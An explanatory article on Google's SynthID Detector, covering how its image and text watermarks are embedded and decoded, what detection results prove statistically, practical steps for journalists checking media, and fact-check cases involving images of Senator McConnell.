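# Google's SynthID Detector: a website for checking media for AI watermarks

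## What the SynthID Detector is and whose media it can check

SynthID Detector is a free Google website that checks whether an image, video or audio file carries SynthID, a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory. These watermarks are signals that AI tools hide in the content of the files they make, which software can detect but people do not notice. Google announced the website on 20 May 2025 for journalists, media professionals and researchers, and opened it to everyone on 7 October 2026. It detects watermarks from Google's own AI tools and from some tools made by OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, a South Korean internet company. It finds nothing in files from AI tools that do not use SynthID, just as it finds nothing in ordinary photographs.

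### Three kinds of check for AI-made media

Anyone who wants to know whether AI made a file can look for a watermark, read the file's metadata, or have software judge the content by its appearance.

A watermark check works only if the company behind the AI tool added the mark when the tool made the file, and the person checking has a decoder, the program that looks for that particular mark. The advantage of a watermark is that it is part of the picture or sound, so a screenshot of a marked image usually keeps the mark. But a watermark holds little information, often not much more than which company's tool added it.

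Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the content, and it can hold much more than a watermark can. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google and OpenAI. Its Content Credentials are a signed record of a file's provenance, meaning where the file came from and how people or programs changed it. Camera makers and news organisations use the same standard, so credentials can also support a claim that a photograph is genuine. But credentials are easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) notes that uploading, downloading, reformatting, resizing or taking a screenshot of a file can remove or break them. For that reason, OpenAI now puts both Content Credentials and SynthID in its images.

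Software that judges media by its appearance needs no help from the company that made the AI tool, so in principle it can detect video from a company that doesn't mark its output. The EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, describes one such program, which NVIDIA released in summer 2026 for newsrooms and content moderators. It searches a video for statistical traces that AI generators often leave, scores each frame, and estimates the probability that the whole video is synthetic. The EBU had mixed results with the demo. People can also try to judge media by eye. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* suggests looking for garbled text, badly formed hands or teeth, and inconsistent shadows.

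SynthID Detector checks media only for SynthID watermarks. Its front page carries the warning "This is not a general AI detector," according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). The detector does not read Content Credentials or assess whether a face looks wrong. Gemini, Google's AI assistant, checks for both SynthID and Content Credentials and adds some reasoning of its own about the image. People who say they "checked it with Google" may therefore have relied on different evidence, so it is worth asking which tool they used.

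### From a waitlist to a public website

Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president at Google DeepMind, announced the portal. Kohli (2025) wrote in *SynthID Detector* that a user would upload an image, audio track, video or piece of text, and the portal would scan it for the watermark. If it found one, it would also highlight the areas of an image or segments of an audio track most likely to carry it. This matters for partly genuine files, such as a real photograph with one AI-made object.

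The detector did less at launch than described. According to a footnote, detection for video and text would follow "in the coming weeks", so at first it could check only images and audio. Only early testers could use it, while journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waitlist. By then, Google had watermarked over 10 billion pieces of content.

The public was first able to check images for SynthID in the Gemini app, while journalists and media professionals were still testing the Detector portal. From 20 November 2025, anyone could upload an image to the app and ask whether Google's AI had made it, according to *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025). Gemini could check video from December, and audio by the following May. On 19 May 2026, Google added image checks to Search through Google Lens, AI Mode and Circle to Search.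 Chrome was to follow "within weeks", according to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create*.

At that point Google seemed to have given up on a separate website. *Google is trying to make deepfake detection more accessible for everyone* (Weatherbed, 2026) reports that Kohli told The Verge the company had scrapped its dedicated portal. Weatherbed pointed out that people who wanted to avoid generative AI would then have to use Google's AI products to check for Google's AI. Less than five months later the portal opened to everyone. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page describes the 2025 launch, the testing and feedback that followed, and the public release, but doesn't mention a cancellation. Testers may never have lost their access, since the EBU's survey of that summer's detectors still listed a dashboard for early testers and fact-checking journalists. Articles from mid-2026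 that describe the portal as cancelled are out of date.

The public version is available worldwide in English to anyone who signs in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. It does not accept text, unlike the version Kohli announced in 2025. On an older copy of Google DeepMind's web page *SynthID*, the company invited people to upload an "image, video, audio file, or text snippet". The current page lists images, video and audio, and Google does not explain the change there.

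The portal cannot check text, such as a suspicious press release or student essay, although text watermarks still exist. Google released its own as open source, so any developer can build it into a model, and OpenAI began to watermark ChatGPT's text in the same week that the portal opened (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone to check for AI-made media*). Uploading a screenshot of the text does not help, because the portal would look for a watermark in the screenshot's pixels, and a text watermark is in the choice of words.

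### The companies whose marks the portal reads

The SynthID Detector has covered Google's own tools the longest. These include Gemini, the image generator Imagen, the music generator Lyria and the video generator Veo. The other companies on the list had to adopt SynthID, so it helps to know what each one marks and when it started.

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, was the first outside company to use the watermark. Early in 2025 it partnered with Google to mark video from the preview service of Cosmos, its family of "world models", which generate realistic footage of physical scenes. Developers use these models mostly to train and test robots and self-driving cars, so a newsroom will seldom need to check their video. The preview service is a hosted version that developers can try on NVIDIA's website. Kohli's announcement mentioned only that service, and not copies of Cosmos that developers run on their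 own machines, so the portal may not recognise everything an NVIDIA model produces.

When Google announced the portal, it also announced a partnership with GetReal Security, a company that verifies media for its clients. The partnership was meant to let a firm outside Google detect SynthID watermarks, adding a second place where a professional check can find them. It does not increase the number of watermarked files.

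OpenAI matters much more for everyday checking, because so many people make pictures with ChatGPT. On 19 May 2026, OpenAI announced that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API (which lets other companies' software use its models) would carry SynthID. It added audio on 31 July. An image that ChatGPT made in March 2026, for example, therefore has no SynthID mark. It may still have Content Credentials, which OpenAI started to attach to images in 2024, but the portal does not read those.

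OpenAI lists SynthID for images and audio only, and warns that coverage varies by product, model and file type. Going by that list, the portal would find no SynthID watermark in video from OpenAI's tools. Users could easily assume otherwise, because the portal accepts video and lists OpenAI among the companies whose media it can detect.

It is less clear which Kakao media the detector can check. Google (2026) announced in May at I/O, its developer conference, that Kakao was adopting SynthID along with OpenAI and ElevenLabs, a company known for AI-generated voices. Weatherbed noted that Google did not specify which models or content this would apply to. By October, the portal's list included Kakao but not ElevenLabs. The list in Google's post, which Kitson (2026) reprinted in *Google's AI content detector now available to the public*, names OpenAI, NVIDIA, Kakao "and soon Apple", with no specific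 date for Apple. Despite the May announcement, then, a clean result for a suspected ElevenLabs voice clone means little.

Some very large producers of AI media do not take part in SynthID. Meta marks its images with its own watermark, Content Seal. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses invisible watermarks and C2PA metadata for media from TikTok, the video editor CapCut and several other apps. According to the EBU, both companies opened public checkers for their own material in summer 2026. A person with an image of unknown origin may have to check it on several of these sites.

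The portal does save some of those visits, because Gemini currently recognises SynthID only in content from Google's tools and OpenAI's checker looks only for OpenAI's signals. In *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, Simons (2026) gave this limit as the main reason to welcome the portal. For example, Gemini's SynthID check would not find a match for a picture that ChatGPT made in June 2026, though Gemini might still identify the picture from its Content Credentials if those had survived. The portal can find the watermark directly.

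### How much media carries the mark

In October 2026 Google put the total watermarked with SynthID since 2023 at more than 180 billion images and videos, along with 240,000 years of audio. Constantin reported that Google's built-in checks in Search, the Gemini app and Chrome were handling over one million requests a day. That figure excludes the portal, which had only just opened.

Google counted 20 billion pieces of content in November 2025. By 19 May 2026, Rijo reports, the count was over 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. The audio total had quadrupled in less than five months. Use of the checks also grew. By the same date, people had used verification in the Gemini app 50 million times, or about 280,000 times a day since its launch in November. The October rate is more than three times as high, although it includes Search and Chrome.

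People still check files for the watermark far less often than AI tools add it. If the total number of watermarked images and videos rose from about 100 billion to about 180 billion between May and October, AI tools were marking more than half a billion files a day, several hundred for every request to check one. The share of all AI-made media that carries SynthID would be more useful to someone with a single doubtful file, but it can't be calculated from these totals because other companies' tools may produce a large amount of unmarked media.

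### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial, with exceptions such as standard editing aids. The EBU says the labelling duty applies from 2 August 2026 and covers all AI-generated or modified content, which is broader than the article's wording. Article 50 does not require companies to run a free public detector.

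California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, requires generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool for checking whether an image, video or audio file came from their own system. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed this requirement from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The law therefore does not require Google to detect watermarks in media from OpenAI's or Kakao's systems.

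OpenAI said in October 2026 that it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act". Kohli's stated reason for opening the portal, given in the October post, was that as AI tools improve, clear context about online content "helps you make informed decisions about what to trust".

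## How the detector decides whether a file carries a watermark

SynthID Detector checks an image with a decoder, a neural network trained to recognise the watermark. The decoder scores the image, and the system reports a watermark if the score is high enough. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the fullest public account of the method. It describes the system that marks Google's own AI images and tests SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partner companies. Google has not published the portal's threshold or other settings, so the paper shows how the portal probably works but doesn't give the portal's error rates.

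### An image's path through the system

Suppose someone asks Gemini for a picture of a flooded street. After the image generator finishes the picture, a separate program, the encoder, adds a watermark by changing the pixels very slightly. The user crops the picture and posts it on a social network, which compresses it. A journalist saves that copy and uploads it to the portal. The decoder doesn't have the original picture or the user's prompt, so it can only look for what is left of the watermark in the copy.

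The pattern that the encoder adds depends on the image. This makes it harder to copy the watermark from one image to another.

SynthID's encoder adds the watermark to finished pictures, so it can mark the output of any image generator, and a single decoder can check for the result. This changes every picture slightly and adds a short delay after generation. Google could instead have built the watermark into the process of generating the picture. Some methods of that kind cause no loss of quality, but they tie the watermark to one model, and often to one version of it. A checking service would then need a decoder for each model, or one trained to cover them all.

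Watermarked pictures stay in circulation for years, so the decoder has to keep recognising marks from older encoders. But Google can update the decoder at any time, so the same file might get a different result a month later. Any record of a check should therefore include its date.

### What the encoder and decoder learn

The developers train the encoder and decoder towards a shared goal. The decoder should recognise marked images after ordinary edits and should not react to unmarked images after the same edits, while the encoder keeps the visible change below a set limit. Gowal and colleagues write this as:

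$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is an image, $f$ is the encoder and $f(x)$ is the marked version. $\tau$ is a random edit, such as a crop or a change of brightness. The decoder $g$ should output +1 for a marked image and −1 for an unmarked one, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong output. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many images and edits. $d$ measures how different two images look, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed.

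Because the formula averages over edits, a mark scores well if it survives everyday handling. A high score does not guarantee that the mark will survive an edit designed to remove it.

The limit $\epsilon$ forces a compromise, because a stronger pattern survives rougher treatment but people are more likely to see it. The payload, extra bits that can distinguish one model or company from another, makes the compromise harder because more bits have to fit into the same faint change. SynthID-O carries 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Its developers treat detecting the watermark and reading the payload as separate tasks, so the decoder can detect the watermark even when it misreads part of the payload.

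Some pictures leave little room for a hidden pattern. Gowal and colleagues list logos with a few flat colours, pixel art, sparse drawings and black-and-white photographs. They add that a company can choose not to mark nearly uniform images. A flat logo made with a tool that uses SynthID could therefore have no watermark.

### From a score to a verdict

The simplest decision rule is a fixed threshold. After training, the developers run the decoder on many unmarked images and set the threshold at a score that only a small share of them reach. If one unmarked image in 1,000 reaches it, the false positive rate is 0.1%.

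For large-scale use, Gowal and colleagues prefer a rule based on conformal p-values, which compare a new file's score directly with the scores of known files. They keep two collections for this purpose, one of unmarked images and one of marked images. For the unmarked collection, with $n$ images, the calculation is:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of unmarked images that score at least as high as the file}}{n+1}$$

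Suppose the collection has 9,999 unmarked images and 4 of them score at least as high as the uploaded file. Then $p=(1+4)/10{,}000=0.0005$. Such a high score would be rare for an unmarked image, and a system with a limit of 0.001 would reject the idea that the file is unmarked. If 10 images scored that high, $p$ would be over the limit. With only 99 images in the collection, $p$ could never fall below 0.01, however high the file scored.

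A second p-value compares the file with the marked collection. It is the share of marked images that score no higher than the file, so a very small value means the score would be unusually low for a marked image. Having both values allows the system to abstain. For example, a badly compressed file might have a p-value of 0.02 against the unmarked collection and 0.015 against the marked one. If the limit for each is 0.001, the system can't rule out that the file is marked or that it is unmarked, so it should give no verdict.

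The portal does not seem to have a separate result for such cases. Rijo reports that it gives one of two answers, and that "not detected" means it found no confident signal. If the portal's decoder does abstain, the user would presumably see "not detected", as they would for an ordinary photograph.

This method can guarantee a maximum false positive rate without assuming that scores follow a particular distribution. *Watermarking* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI companies' marks under the EU's AI Act, points out that an average measured on a benchmark gives no such guarantee for a later file. The proposal also uses two p-values so that an auditor can set separate limits for wrongly attributing a file to a company and wrongly clearing it.

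The guarantee holds only if the unmarked collection resembles the unmarked files that people actually upload. If the collection held only professional photographs, for example, the guaranteed error rate might not apply to screenshots or heavily processed phone pictures. Developers can make the collection more realistic by adding several edited copies of each image, but this doubles the guaranteed error rate. Gowal and colleagues say they never saw that increase in practice. Even a valid p-value describes how unmarked files score in general, not the probability that a particular file is unmarked.

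### How SynthID-O performed in Google DeepMind's tests

To test robustness, Gowal and colleagues applied 30 kinds of edit to 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. The edits included colour changes, added noise, overlaid text or logos, lower image quality, rotations, crops, and combinations of edits. One version of the test applied each edit at a random strength, and the other used the most severe strength in the permitted range. They set each method's threshold so that its false positive rate, averaged over the harshest edits, was 0.1%.

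SynthID-O had the highest overall true positive rate of the eight methods. The next best was Watermark Anything (WAM), from Meta.

| Edits applied | Marks found, SynthID-O | Marks found, WAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| All kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All kinds, harshest settings | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Rotations, crops and similar, harshest settings | 99.97% | 76.04% |
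| Combined edits, harshest settings | 98.06% | 55.96% |

Even after the harshest combinations of edits, the detector missed the SynthID-O watermark in only about 2 of every 100 photographs. The payload was less robust, as the decoder read only 89.46% of its bits correctly, or about 14 errors in a 136-bit message. Repeating information within the payload can compensate for some of these errors, but the detector may still find a watermark in a heavily edited file without being able to read its payload reliably.

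Image size also had some effect. The main test used images of 512 by 512 pixels. When the researchers instead kept the photographs at their original sizes, which were somewhat smaller on average, SynthID-O's result under the harshest settings fell to between 97% and 98%.

The researchers also tested whether people could see the marks. They generated 1,000 pictures with Imagen and collected 10,000 ratings for each watermarking method, half for marked pictures and half for unmarked ones. Raters looked for visible flaws in one picture at a time, without the original, as an ordinary viewer would. The researchers excluded raters who missed too many obvious flaws in control pictures. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws. StegaStamp, an older method that withstood noise and compression very well, added the most, so some of its robustness came from a mark that people could see.

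These are good results, but they come from the watermark's developer. The researchers set the false positive rate at 0.1% and did not measure it on the mix of files that users upload to the portal. They also did not test the portal itself or OpenAI's marked images. The robustness figures are for photographs watermarked across the whole image, but newsrooms also receive real photographs in which AI changed one part. The paper lists such partial watermarks as future work.

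### Independent measurements from 2026

Ali (2026), a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, published an early outside test of SynthID in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*. Ali used OpenAI's checker rather than Google's portal to test 200 real photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014, and 200 images that people had posted on X in April 2026 as outputs of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 model.

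The checker found no watermark in the 200 real photographs. Two open-source detectors that judge images by their appearance wrongly flagged 38 and 22 of them. This is encouraging for SynthID, but the sample is too small to confirm a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%. Zero errors in 200 photographs is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.83%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 photographs without an error.

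The checker found the watermark in 36 of the 200 AI images. Most of the images probably never had a watermark, so this 18% is not a detection rate. All 36 were among the 55 images posted on or after 25 April, and the checker found no watermark in the 145 posted earlier. OpenAI therefore seems to have started marking images more than three weeks before it announced the change on 19 May. Some of the 19 later images without a detected mark may be older than their posting dates, or OpenAI may have introduced the watermark gradually. The test shows that the mark can survive posting on X, which strips out metadata.

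Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's own detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation. An error rate can't be calculated from these five disputed images without knowing how many unmarked images were checked and being certain how each of the five was made. But they are a reason not to assume that the 0.1% in the SynthID-O test applies to the portal.

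### Video and audio

SynthID hides the watermark in a video's pixels, as it does for images. The decoder has many frames to examine, and a marked clip can be part of a longer unmarked recording. In audio, SynthID hides the watermark in the mix of low and high frequencies that makes up the sound at each moment. The encoder can add much of the watermark to video and audio while the AI model is still generating the rest, but an image has to be finished first.

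According to Rijo, the portal shows which segments of a video or audio file carry the watermark. For an image, it reports only whether a watermark is present, without the highlighted areas Kohli had announced. Gowal and colleagues expect their general conclusions about deployment and attacks to apply to audio, but they give detection rates only for images, so a compressed voice message may not keep its watermark as well as a compressed photograph does.

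### Text

SynthID's text watermark, which the portal doesn't check, can't be embedded in pixels or sound. It is added while the language model is choosing its words, rather than by an encoder that alters the finished text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID turns the draw into a knockout tournament. The software combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to produce a seed, a number it uses to assign every token a 0 or a 1 for each round. In an example with three rounds, the model draws eight candidates in the usual way, and the software pairs them off. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate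 with a 0, and chance decides ties. The four winners go on to the second round, which uses different 0s and 1s, and the two winners of that round meet in the third, which again uses new values. The winner of the third round becomes the next token.

Anyone with the key can later recreate the zeros and ones without running the language model. The basic score is their average over the whole text:

$$\text{Score}=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t,r_t)$$

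Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $m$ is the number of rounds, and $g_\ell(x_t,r_t)$ is the value, 0 or 1, that token $x_t$ receives in round $\ell$ from the seed $r_t$. These values should average about one half in text written without the key, because its author's choices don't depend on them. The average should be higher in watermarked text, and the software compares it with a threshold.

Predictable text carries little signal because the tournament has few different tokens to choose between. When two different tokens meet in the first round, the winner has a 1 three-quarters of the time, because only one of them needs to have a 1. But after "The capital of France is", nearly every candidate will be "Paris". When both tokens are "Paris", the winner has a 1 only half the time, as in unmarked text. Short texts are also hard to judge, because an unmarked text of a few dozen tokens can score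 well above one half by luck. Over several hundred tokens, the luck tends to even out. Dathathri and colleagues also let the system abstain when the score is unclear.

When Google tested the watermark on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, it had no noticeable effect on quality. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates for marked and unmarked text differed by no more than 0.02%, which was not statistically significant. Rewording text damages its watermark more than cropping damages an image's, because each replaced word removes evidence and changes the seeds for the next four tokens. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) cites an independent trial on Gemma, Google's open model, in which paraphrasing removed the detectable mark in four of five cases.

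## How to check a file and what each result proves

The first step is to choose a tool. The SynthID Detector portal is usually best for a file of unknown origin because it reads watermarks from all four companies on its list. Gemini and OpenAI's verification page each still read only their own company's watermarks in October 2026, according to Google's help page and Simons.

| | SynthID Detector | Gemini | OpenAI's page |
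|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID watermarks it reads | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Kakao | Google | OpenAI |
| Reads Content Credentials | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio | Images, audio |

Gemini and OpenAI's page are still useful for a second check, because they read Content Credentials. Unlike the portal, Gemini can also answer that it isn't clear whether Google's AI made or edited a file. Google says two common reasons are that the picture has too little detail to hold a watermark or that the edit was probably too small to leave a detectable one.

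Google suggests asking Gemini whether Google's AI created or edited the file, or simply whether a video is real. The first question is better, because the answer to the second may mix the watermark result with Gemini's own reasoning about how the video looks.

### Finding the best copy

The next step is to find the earliest and best copy of the file. According to Rijo's summary of the portal's FAQ, users should upload the highest-quality version available, because heavy compression and editing make detection less accurate. A picture that has passed through several messaging apps may have lost quality each time. Users can ask the sender for the original, or look for the first post with reverse image search, which finds matching pictures online.

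An early copy also shows what the file was like before others changed it. If someone posts a genuine photograph on Monday and someone else brightens it with Google's AI on Tuesday, only Tuesday's copy should carry a watermark.

A screenshot will do if you have nothing better. For Gemini, Google advises cropping it tightly around the image and not uploading a collage of several pictures, and the same precautions make sense for the portal. Photographing a screen is riskier, as the EBU saw Google's detector miss an image made with Google's AI when it was uploaded that way.

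It is better not to improve the copy with an AI tool before uploading it. If the tool uses SynthID, sharpening or enlarging a genuine photograph could add the watermark that the portal detects.

### Signing in and uploading

The portal requires a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. Simons asked Google about other ways to log in and about checking files without logging in, and a representative replied that those three accounts were the only options. gen-ai.news' *Google Opens SynthID AI Detection to the Public* (2026) incorrectly says the site needs no account. An earlier gen-ai.news item, *Google’s SynthID AI Detector is Now Freely Available to Everyone* (2026), describes it as accessible without a Google account, which is true only for people who have an OpenAI or Apple account.

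Rijo lists 20 accepted file formats:

- Images: JPG, JPEG, PNG, BMP, WEBP, AVIF, HEIC, HEIF, TIFF, TIF and GIF
- Video: MP4, MOV and WEBM
- Audio: WAV, MP3, OGG, FLAC, AAC and M4A

A journalist would have to extract a picture from a PDF before checking it, and convert a video from an unsupported format such as AVI. The conversion should compress the video as little as possible.

The EBU gave a file size limit of 100 MB for Google's detector in summer 2026, before the public version opened. Gemini has the same limit, and videos checked there must also be shorter than 90 seconds and audio files shorter than an hour. In any 24 hours, Gemini allows about 10 checks each for images, videos and audio files, up to a total of five minutes of video and three hours of audio. The detector also has daily limits, which may differ from Gemini's.

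The portal's terms ban bulk checking by software, so a newsroom can't use it to scan every incoming file automatically. Staff have to choose which files to check and upload them by hand. The ban also makes the portal less useful to people who want to remove watermarks, because with unlimited checks they could keep altering a file until the result changed.

Whoever runs the check should immediately record the exact wording of the result, the date, the tool and where the copy came from, and should keep the uploaded file. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, lets a colleague confirm later that they have the same copy, because even a tiny change to the file produces a different code.

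### Sensitive files

Rijo reports that the portal deletes an upload once it has returned the result, but keeps a digital fingerprint, or signature, of the file for 24 hours. But the newsroom still has to send the file to Google, through an account that may identify the journalist. If editors have promised a source that nobody outside the newsroom will see a leaked photograph, they should not upload it.

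For less sensitive material, journalists can use a shared newsroom account so that the check isn't linked to one reporter. They can also remove location and camera details from the copy they upload. This doesn't affect the SynthID check, but they should keep the original, since removing the metadata can also remove Content Credentials.

The reported deletion terms apply to the portal. A file uploaded to Gemini becomes part of a chat, so a newsroom should read Gemini's privacy terms before uploading the same file there.

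### What "watermark detected" means

According to the portal's FAQ, "watermark detected" means the signal is present and an AI model that uses SynthID likely generated or edited the file. Constantin describes Google's sample result, which states that the media "was made or edited with Google AI" and that the file may have changed since.

People can easily drop the words "or edited" when they repeat the result. Even Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, introduced the portal as a way to identify content "created using" AI from Google or its partners. Simons wrote that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file, which also leaves out editing. The portal could give the same result whether someone used AI to remove a litter bin from the background of a photograph or to put a politician in a room the politician never entered.

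Finding a watermark does not settle whether the scene is false. A photograph that someone sharpened with AI may show a real event. Someone could also have altered the file with ordinary editing software after the AI tool added its watermark, so AI might not be responsible for the disputed part. A person who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could even make a trivial AI edit and circulate the marked copy.

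For video and audio, the portal shows which part of the file carries the watermark. It doesn't do this for images, although Kohli had promised it would. A journalist can go straight to the marked passage in a recorded interview, but gets no help finding a face added to a photograph of a crowd. Cropping the photograph and checking each piece is a poor substitute, because small pieces give the decoder less data and a watermark in one piece doesn't prove that AI changed anything visible there.

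The flagged segments are also approximate. Google says that when Gemini flags part of a video, the watermark may not be present throughout that part. It would be sensible to read the portal's segments the same way.

### What "watermark not detected" means

According to the portal's FAQ, "watermark not detected" doesn't entirely rule out AI generation or manipulation. The file may come from an AI model that doesn't use SynthID, or that didn't use it yet when the file was made. Heavy editing may also have damaged the watermark.

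Google's help page for Gemini says that if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the image or video. But the same page also says that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. It is therefore safer to treat a negative result as inconclusive, both in Gemini and in the portal.

How much a clean result proves depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a politician claims that a rival's staff made an embarrassing picture with Gemini last week. Google's tools mark their images, so a clean result on a good copy is strong evidence against that claim. It is much weaker evidence that the picture isn't AI-made, because the staff could have used one of the many tools that don't add SynthID.

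### How likely a result is to be right

The chance that a "detected" result is right depends on the detector's error rates and on what share of the files people check are marked. The examples below use SynthID-O's true positive rate of 99.72% and false positive rate of 0.1%, because the portal's own rates are not public. The shares of marked and AI-made files are invented.

If $s$ is the share of files that are marked, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then:

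$$P(\text{marked}\mid\text{detected})=\frac{s\,t}{s\,t+(1-s)\,f}$$

Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 files and 1,000 of them are marked. The detector finds about 997 of those. It also wrongly reports a watermark in about 9 of the 9,000 unmarked files. Of the 1,006 alarms, 997 are right, or about 99%. With fewer marked files, the same detector does much worse:

| Marked files among 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
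|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 997 | 9 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

An alarm is therefore more likely to be correct when there was already good reason to suspect the file. A picture desk that routinely checked its own staff's photographs would be closer to the bottom row, while a fact-checker who checked only suspicious viral images would probably be closer to the top.

The FAQ describes false alarms as very rare but gives no number, and people have disputed some of the results from Google's detector. If the false positive rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, the share of alarms that were correct would fall to about 92% with 1,000 marked files and 9% with 10. Uploading the same file again wouldn't help much, because the same decoder would probably make the same mistake.

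Even a correct positive result in these examples shows only that the file carries a watermark, not that AI made the whole file or that the file is misleading.

A clean result doesn't rule out AI, mainly because some AI-made files have no SynthID watermark. Suppose AI tools made 600 of 1,000 files, and 300 of those 600 carry SynthID. Before the check, each file has a 60% chance of being AI-made. The detector finds 299 of the 300 marked files and raises almost no false alarms, so about 700 files get a clean result. About 300 of these are AI-made files that never had a watermark, so a file with a clean result still has a 43% chance of being AI-made.

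Even with a perfect decoder, a file with a clean result would have a 43% chance of being AI-made, because some AI-made files don't carry a SynthID watermark. If wider adoption put SynthID in 540 of the 600 AI-made files, a clean result would lower the chance of AI origin from 60% to about 13%.

The numbers are very different for the politician's claim about Gemini. If the chance that Gemini made the picture was 50% before the check, a clean result would lower it to about 0.3% at SynthID-O's rates. This assumes that Gemini would have marked the picture and that nobody deliberately removed the watermark.

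### What to do after each result

After a "detected" result, a journalist still needs to find out what AI changed. Reverse image search may turn up an earlier copy without a watermark, and comparing the two can show whether someone removed a blemish or added a person. If the original file still has Content Credentials, Gemini can show its edit history and whether anyone used AI. The journalist should also ask the person who supplied the file which tools they used. Until the journalist knows what changed, a newsroom can accurately report that the portal found a watermark from an AI tool, but it shouldn't call the picture fake on that evidence alone.

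Content Credentials are also the best next check after a "not detected" result, because they can identify an AI tool that doesn't use SynthID or support a claim that a camera took the picture. A message that the credentials are invalid isn't proof of forgery, since the cause might be older software or a bug. Gemini accepts only version 2.2 and later of the standard, from products on C2PA's approved list, and it can't read credentials that an app stores separately from the file. If the file has no credentials, other metadata may still show a camera model, a date or traces of editing software.

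Other companies' detectors can cover some of the remaining AI tools, and it makes sense to start with the one that matches the file's history. A clip that first appeared on TikTok is worth running through TikTok's checker, which accepts images up to 20 MB and videos up to 100 MB. Meta's checker looks for marks from Meta's tools. It accepts uploads and public web addresses, and limits videos to 50 MB. The EBU cites a July 2026 Reuters analysis in which the checker missed some of Meta's own AI images after cropping, so it is important to use an uncropped copy there too.

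Suspected OpenAI video is harder to check. OpenAI's page doesn't accept video, so some journalists and researchers upload screenshots from it instead, the EBU reports. A match would be informative, but the lack of one would mean little, because OpenAI doesn't list video among the media it marks with SynthID. NVIDIA's detector can assess video without a watermark, so it could at least provide a second check. Its demo accepts files up to 100 MB and can be slow.

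Even if all these sites return clean results, the file could have come from one of the many AI tools that none of them covers. The most useful evidence is then likely to come from the original source. A photographer can often supply the original camera file and the pictures taken just before and after it, and other witnesses may have recorded the same event from a different angle.

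## How checks have fared in newsrooms and what experts concluded

Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky went into hospital on 14 June 2026 and largely disappeared from public view. On 7 July, an account on X posted a picture that appeared to show him on life support. The picture spread quickly on X and Reddit, and within about a day fact-checkers found a SynthID watermark in it.

*FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* (Payne, 2026), published by the American fact-checking website Lead Stories, describes uploading the picture to OpenAI's verification page, which detected a SynthID watermark and attributed the picture to OpenAI's tools. Snopes, another fact-checking site, also found the watermark and reported on 8 July that the picture was AI-generated. According to TNW's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026), the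 watermark had survived screenshots as people shared the picture across platforms.

The watermark showed that someone had used an OpenAI tool to make or edit the picture. They could have retouched a real hospital photograph, but Payne found faults all over the picture, so AI had probably made all of it. The tubes and wires merged without connecting to anything, the skin and gown looked almost like plastic, and the machines in the background had illogical shapes. Payne also searched Google News and Yahoo News and found no credible report that McConnell was on life support.

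Headlines in TNW and eWeek (*Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*, 2026) credited Google's SynthID. Google developed the watermark, but the picture came from OpenAI's tools, and in July Gemini could detect only watermarks from Google's own tools. A journalist who checked the picture only in Gemini would probably have found no watermark. The portal, which detects both companies' watermarks, opened to the public three months later.

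### The photograph that McConnell's office released

On 12 July, McConnell's office published a photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, Elaine Chao. Some social media users said that AI had made this one too, and others said it was from 2023. McCullough (2026) checked it for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*. Neither Google's nor OpenAI's tool found a watermark or other signal, but that couldn't show the photograph was real.

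McCullough therefore turned to two forensics experts. Matthew Stamm of Drexel University analysed the pixels with a technique from his laboratory, while Hany Farid's team examined the faces, lighting and shading. Neither found evidence of AI generation. Farid has a commercial interest in this field because he co-founded GetReal Security, Google's partner on SynthID detection, but Stamm reached the same result separately.

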